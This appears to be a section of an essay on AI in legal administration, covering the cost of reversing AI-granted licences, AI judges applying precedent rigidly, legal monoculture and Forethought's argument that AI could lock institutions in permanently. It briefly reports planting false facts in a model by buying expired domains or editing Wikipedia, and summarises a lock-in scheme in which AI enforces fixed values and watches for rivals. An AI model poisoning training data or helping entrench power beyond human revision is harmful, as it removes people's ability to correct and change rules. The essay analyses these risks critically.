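Suppose an AI system grants 10,000 licences a year under provisional weights. Each holder spends $40,000 on equipment that is useless without the licence and loses a quarter of its remaining value every year. The first year's holders spend $400 million in total. A year later, their equipment is worth $300 million and the next 10,000 holders have spent another $400 million, so compensating everyone would cost $700 million.

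| Just after the grants in | 10,000 licences a year | 100,000 licences a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $400 million | $4 billion |
| Year 2 | $700 million | $7 billion |
| Year 3 | $925 million | $9.25 billion |
| Year 5 | $1.22 billion | $12.2 billion |
| The long run | close to $1.6 billion | close to $16 billion |

The bill levels off near $1.6 billion because at that point the yearly loss of value, a quarter of the total, cancels out the $400 million in new spending.

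These figures assume that the government has to pay every holder in full, which is the most expensive case. If none of the reliance is legitimate, for example because everyone knew the licences were revocable, the government would owe nothing in any row. The holders would still lose the same amount, but they would bear it themselves. *Regents* suggests that a US federal agency would have to consider these losses before cancelling the licences, but not that it would have to pay for them.

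A change of weights also might not make every licence wrong. If the new weights would have refused only one applicant in five, compensation after the third year would fall from $925 million to $185 million. The agency could run the old applications through the AI system again with the new weights and see which results changed. Reviewing 30,000 files by hand would take a long time.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists many wrong decisions in a short period as one of the risks of automation. Reviewing the weights sooner would reduce that risk. If the grants are spread evenly over the year, a review after the first month would cover 833 licences and about $33 million of spending. The agency could also stop granting licences under the old weights after three years and let existing holders carry on. The cost of buying them out would then fall by a quarter each year, to about $220 million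 after five years, but their neighbours would put up with the noise in the meantime.

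## Whether AI judges and administrators would make old rules more rigid

People who apply a law often help to change it. In eighteenth-century England, a thief who stole goods worth 40 shillings from a house could be hanged. Juries that found this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth, and in the nineteenth century Parliament abolished the death penalty for theft. Similarly, a judge may decide that a precedent doesn't quite fit the facts, or a planning officer may ignore a rule that everyone thinks is silly, and eventually a higher court or the legislature changes the rule. An AI system that always applied the rule as written would prevent laws from changing in this way.

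### Precedent and training data

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI models already work a lot like judges. A judge finds patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case, much as a language model finds patterns in its training text and extends them to a new request. When several answers fit the earlier material equally well, both need some other way to choose.

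Caputo pairs two theories of how judges decide cases with two methods of alignment, the work of getting models to act on human values. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should first ask which readings of the law fit the precedents, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo sees similar stages in Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method. The model first learns from text. A second model then picks the better of two answers from the first, using a written list of principles, and training on those choices teaches the first model to prefer the better answers.

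The other pairing is between Cass Sunstein and a University of Washington team's proposal to align models with a stock of example cases. Sunstein stressed that judges reason by analogy and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. The team asked legal experts which facts, such as a user's age, would change their view of a case, had a language model write variations, and asked members of the public to judge possible responses. When Caputo described the method, nobody had yet used it to train a model. He would combine principles with cases that show what the principles mean. That seems sensible for an interim norm, since "weigh quiet fairly against livelihoods" gives a model very little guidance until someone decides a few cases like the glassblower's.

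The comparison works less well when somebody wants to change a rule. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court replaced its old test for punishing dangerous speech. The Court named a decision it was overruling in its published opinion, so any lawyer could see what had changed and argue about it. Caputo notes that a model trained on case law would have to account for changes like this one. But a developer can retrain the model without telling anyone, and may not know exactly which answers will change.

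Outsiders might also be able to change how an AI judge rules by tampering with web pages it learns from, a method that cannot change a Supreme Court precedent. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a speaker's account of research at Google, which found that someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending $60 on expired web domains or by editing Slovak Wikipedia.

Retraining can be fast, though. Caputo points out that under Constitutional AI, a change to the written principles can spread through the system quickly, whereas the older method requires workers to learn a new policy and rate many answers again. But retraining carries no duty to explain the change to the people who relied on the old answers.

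### Stricter than the judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested how closely OpenAI's GPT-4o sticks to the law. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

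*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), by Posner and Saran, compares GPT-4o with human judges. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges more than precedent did, while GPT-4o followed precedent whoever the defendant was, much as law students had. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more human by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

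Their second experiment, published in 2026, was about which state's law applied when a driver giving a friend a lift had an accident that injured the friend. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the study compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, and varied the place of the accident, the sympathy of the parties, and whether the law gave a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. According to a passage of the study quoted on Hacker News, the judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law under a firm rule, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

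A perfect score is less impressive if the question is technical, as one commenter objected. Calling a score perfect also assumes that a loose standard has one right answer, though standards are meant partly to leave room for judgment.

Posner suspects that the models' consistency may be a weakness. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish but not the pressures that also influence their decisions. This would explain the results quite well, because a judge who bends a precedent usually writes as if she were following it, and a model that learns from her opinion therefore learns to follow precedents.

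Still, neither experiment tested whether a model would overrule a precedent, or included information about how many people had relied on one. A model that follows precedents strictly might follow a new ruling just as strictly, so its formalism could help a reform from the top take effect. Both models are also now well behind the best available.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, thinks predictable AI judges would be good. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model, Judge.AI, applies them. People can also ask it for an advisory opinion before they act. The upholsterer could have used this to find out how the rules applied to her before she paid an architect. But an official opinion would also have given her a stronger claim against the council if the rule later changed.

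### Knowing that a precedent is dead

A model can also enforce an old rule because its training data ends before the rule was overturned. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 got its worst law school grade in administrative law, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* after the model's training data ended.

Letting the model search for current law should fix most of that. Lawyers already use databases that flag overruled cases, and a model can check them too. But the old text in its training data may still influence its answers. Caputo calls these models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to reproduce whatever view is most common in their training data. He is mainly worried about unpopular opinions, but a new ruling that contradicts forty years of judgments is similarly outnumbered.

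Li Zhang, Jaromir Savelka and Kevin Ashley tested this skill more directly in 2025, using 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which one overruled the other. The models did worse on older cases. In open-ended tasks they sometimes said that a case had overruled a later one, which is impossible. These were problems with reading the cases, so a later training date wouldn't necessarily fix them.

Results for newer models are less specific. Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard* has Claude Fable 5 in first place with 88.56 percent, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. LegalBench combines many kinds of legal task, so these totals don't show how often a model relies on a precedent that is no longer valid. The benchmark was published with a task on overruling, but a model only has to identify whether a given sentence overrules an earlier case, which is much easier than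 knowing which cases are still valid.

The hardest cases are those where the court weakens a precedent but denies overruling it, as in *Callais*. No one can tell from a database how much of the precedent is left, and human judges would disagree about it too.

### When every judge is the same judge

That disagreement is useful, and AI could reduce it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns of a "legal monoculture". Companies build most AI agents on a handful of underlying models, so an agent that drafts laws and another that decides cases may share values and blind spots. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. If a court used ChatGPT to interpret that law, the interpretation wouldn't be much of a check on the drafting.

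Suppose 200 judges each apply an old rule once a year, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing to follow it. The chance that at least one refuses is about 98 percent. If copies of one model decide all 200 cases and always agree, there is a 2 percent chance that they all refuse and a 98 percent chance that none does. The average is four refusals a year either way, but under the single model the rule looks settled in most years and, rarely, is refused in every case at once. Kolt also expects law made this way to be brittle.

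It matters when a lone judge refuses to follow a precedent, because Epstein, Landes and Liptak found that the Supreme Court is much more likely to depart from a precedent that other courts have treated negatively. If AI judges in the lower courts all applied a bad precedent without objection, the justices would have less reason to reconsider it.

Enforcement raises a similar problem. Kolt worries that AI could detect and punish even tiny breaches, which would leave little room for civil disobedience. It could also punish people before they get a proper hearing to challenge a law. The 39-shilling juries could not have undervalued the spoons if a system had looked up their price.

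Kolt is equally worried about rules changing too fast. AI systems could issue new rules faster than people can learn them, or adjust rules continuously, and he thinks such rules would hardly count as law. They would also make legitimate reliance almost impossible, because people can't plan around a rule that may change within hours.

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), arguing that the great strength of civic institutions is their ability to adapt within a framework of fixed rules, and that the design of AI systems undermines this ability. Their claim seems too sweeping for a system like Australia's disability scheme, where people still make the value choices. But officials learn that a rule is failing partly by applying it to people in person, and they will learn this more slowly if they see only aggregate results.

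### Rules that never wear out

A much stronger claim is that AI could keep a rule in force more or less for ever. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that it would make extremely durable institutions possible, in roughly four steps:

1. Store the values. Written constitutions leave later readers to argue about what the words mean. A stored AI mind could say how the original values apply to a new situation. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact, and copies in many places would survive local disasters.
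2. Hand the work to AI systems that hold those values. Institutions now depend on people, who have other things they want. This step needs a solution to the alignment problem, which didn't exist when they wrote. They suspect one is achievable with enough time and effort.
3. Stop the values drifting. An AI system that learns on the job might change its mind. The institution could reset it regularly, put difficult questions to fresh copies of the original, or let many copies vote.
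4. Keep rivals out. If the institution already had overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch for anyone building dangerous weapons or a competing institution.

They conclude that such an institution could last millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they claim only that this is feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

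MacAskill applies the argument to a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant country could have AI enforce the text, and reload the original AI to check that its successors hadn't strayed. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of the Supreme Court. The comparison is a little alarming, because much of American constitutional law comes from later judges who read the text differently from the people who wrote it. Under this arrangement, the AI could treat a decision like *Brandenburg* as an error to correct, unless the founders had told it to let interpretations develop.

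The fourth step is the most demanding. No doctrine of precedent or property gives anyone the power to make a rule permanent, and a court doesn't do so by protecting the joiner. But an institution needn't start with the power to last for ever. Short entrenchment can grow into lock-in, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a rule permanent.

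The same process can be benign. MacAskill imagines a leading country pausing frontier AI development for a month, then extending the pause because its leaders have learned they need more time. A commenter, OscarD, replied that people who want fast progress would see the short pause as a slippery slope and so might oppose it.

A wise extension and a creeping takeover can look alike from outside. One useful sign is whether the people voting on renewal could still afford to refuse it. In the licensing scheme, the cost of buying everyone out more than doubles between the first year and the third, even if every official is open-minded. Strict AI enforcement would probably raise that cost further, because people invest more in a rule that everyone has to obey than in one that half the town ignores.

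### Cheaper ways to go back

The same system could also make a rule easier to abandon. If the council changes its weights, it can send new instructions to every copy of the system at once, without retraining officials. The system could also work out who had relied on the old weights and what they stood to lose. Victims of Robodebt must wait until 2028 for individually assessed payments. With good records, AI could probably do most of the work of those assessments in days.

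Rerunning old applications to trace who is owed compensation wouldn't always make reversal cheaper for the government. For 30,000 licences, it could cut the bill from $925 million to $185 million, but only if the council would otherwise have paid everyone. If the council would instead have waited for claims, and only a third of the 6,000 holders who lost their licences would have filed one, it would have paid about $62 million, and tracing would triple the bill. That would be fairer to people who are bad at paperwork, but a council short of money might decide to keep the old rule.

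The claimants will have AI as well. Hill County backed down after one developer sued. If software could find every possible claimant and draft every complaint for a few dollars, a small county might face hundreds of suits over a single moratorium. Good records of reliance would help both sides, and it is hard to guess which would gain more.

A price worked out from licence files would count only the losses that the old rule recognised, as the payments to slave owners did. For example, the files will include what the glassblower paid for her furnace but not how badly her neighbours slept.

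### Who can change the instructions

AI seems likely to make rules harder to change from below, because there will be no clerk to quietly make an exception. Whoever controls the AI's instructions would probably find the rules easier to change, since they can alter every decision in an afternoon. So old rules will be most rigid where nobody has clear authority to replace them, or where the people who profit from them must agree to the change. They will also tend to survive if a single model drafts them, applies them and reports on how well they work.

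Rules are easier to revise if an elected body controls the AI's instructions. Using models from several developers would help preserve some disagreement, as long as training on the same data didn't give them all the same tendencies. Sending a random sample of cases to human judges who don't see the model's answer first would also help. A person who breaks a rule to challenge it could be allowed to wait for the ruling before paying the fine.

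Whoever changes the instructions could also run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases and publish the differences, with reasons. This would provide much of the advantage that an open overruling has over a silent retraining. A lender could see that furnaces had become a riskier investment, and the glassblower could see why she had lost.

However, change from above can be too easy. Clerks who stall have protected people from bad orders as well as bad rules, and an AI system that cancelled 30,000 licences overnight would give nobody time to object. A compulsory delay between publishing new instructions and applying them would give people a chance to sue or to vote the council out. It would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody other than the council should probably decide what counts as one.
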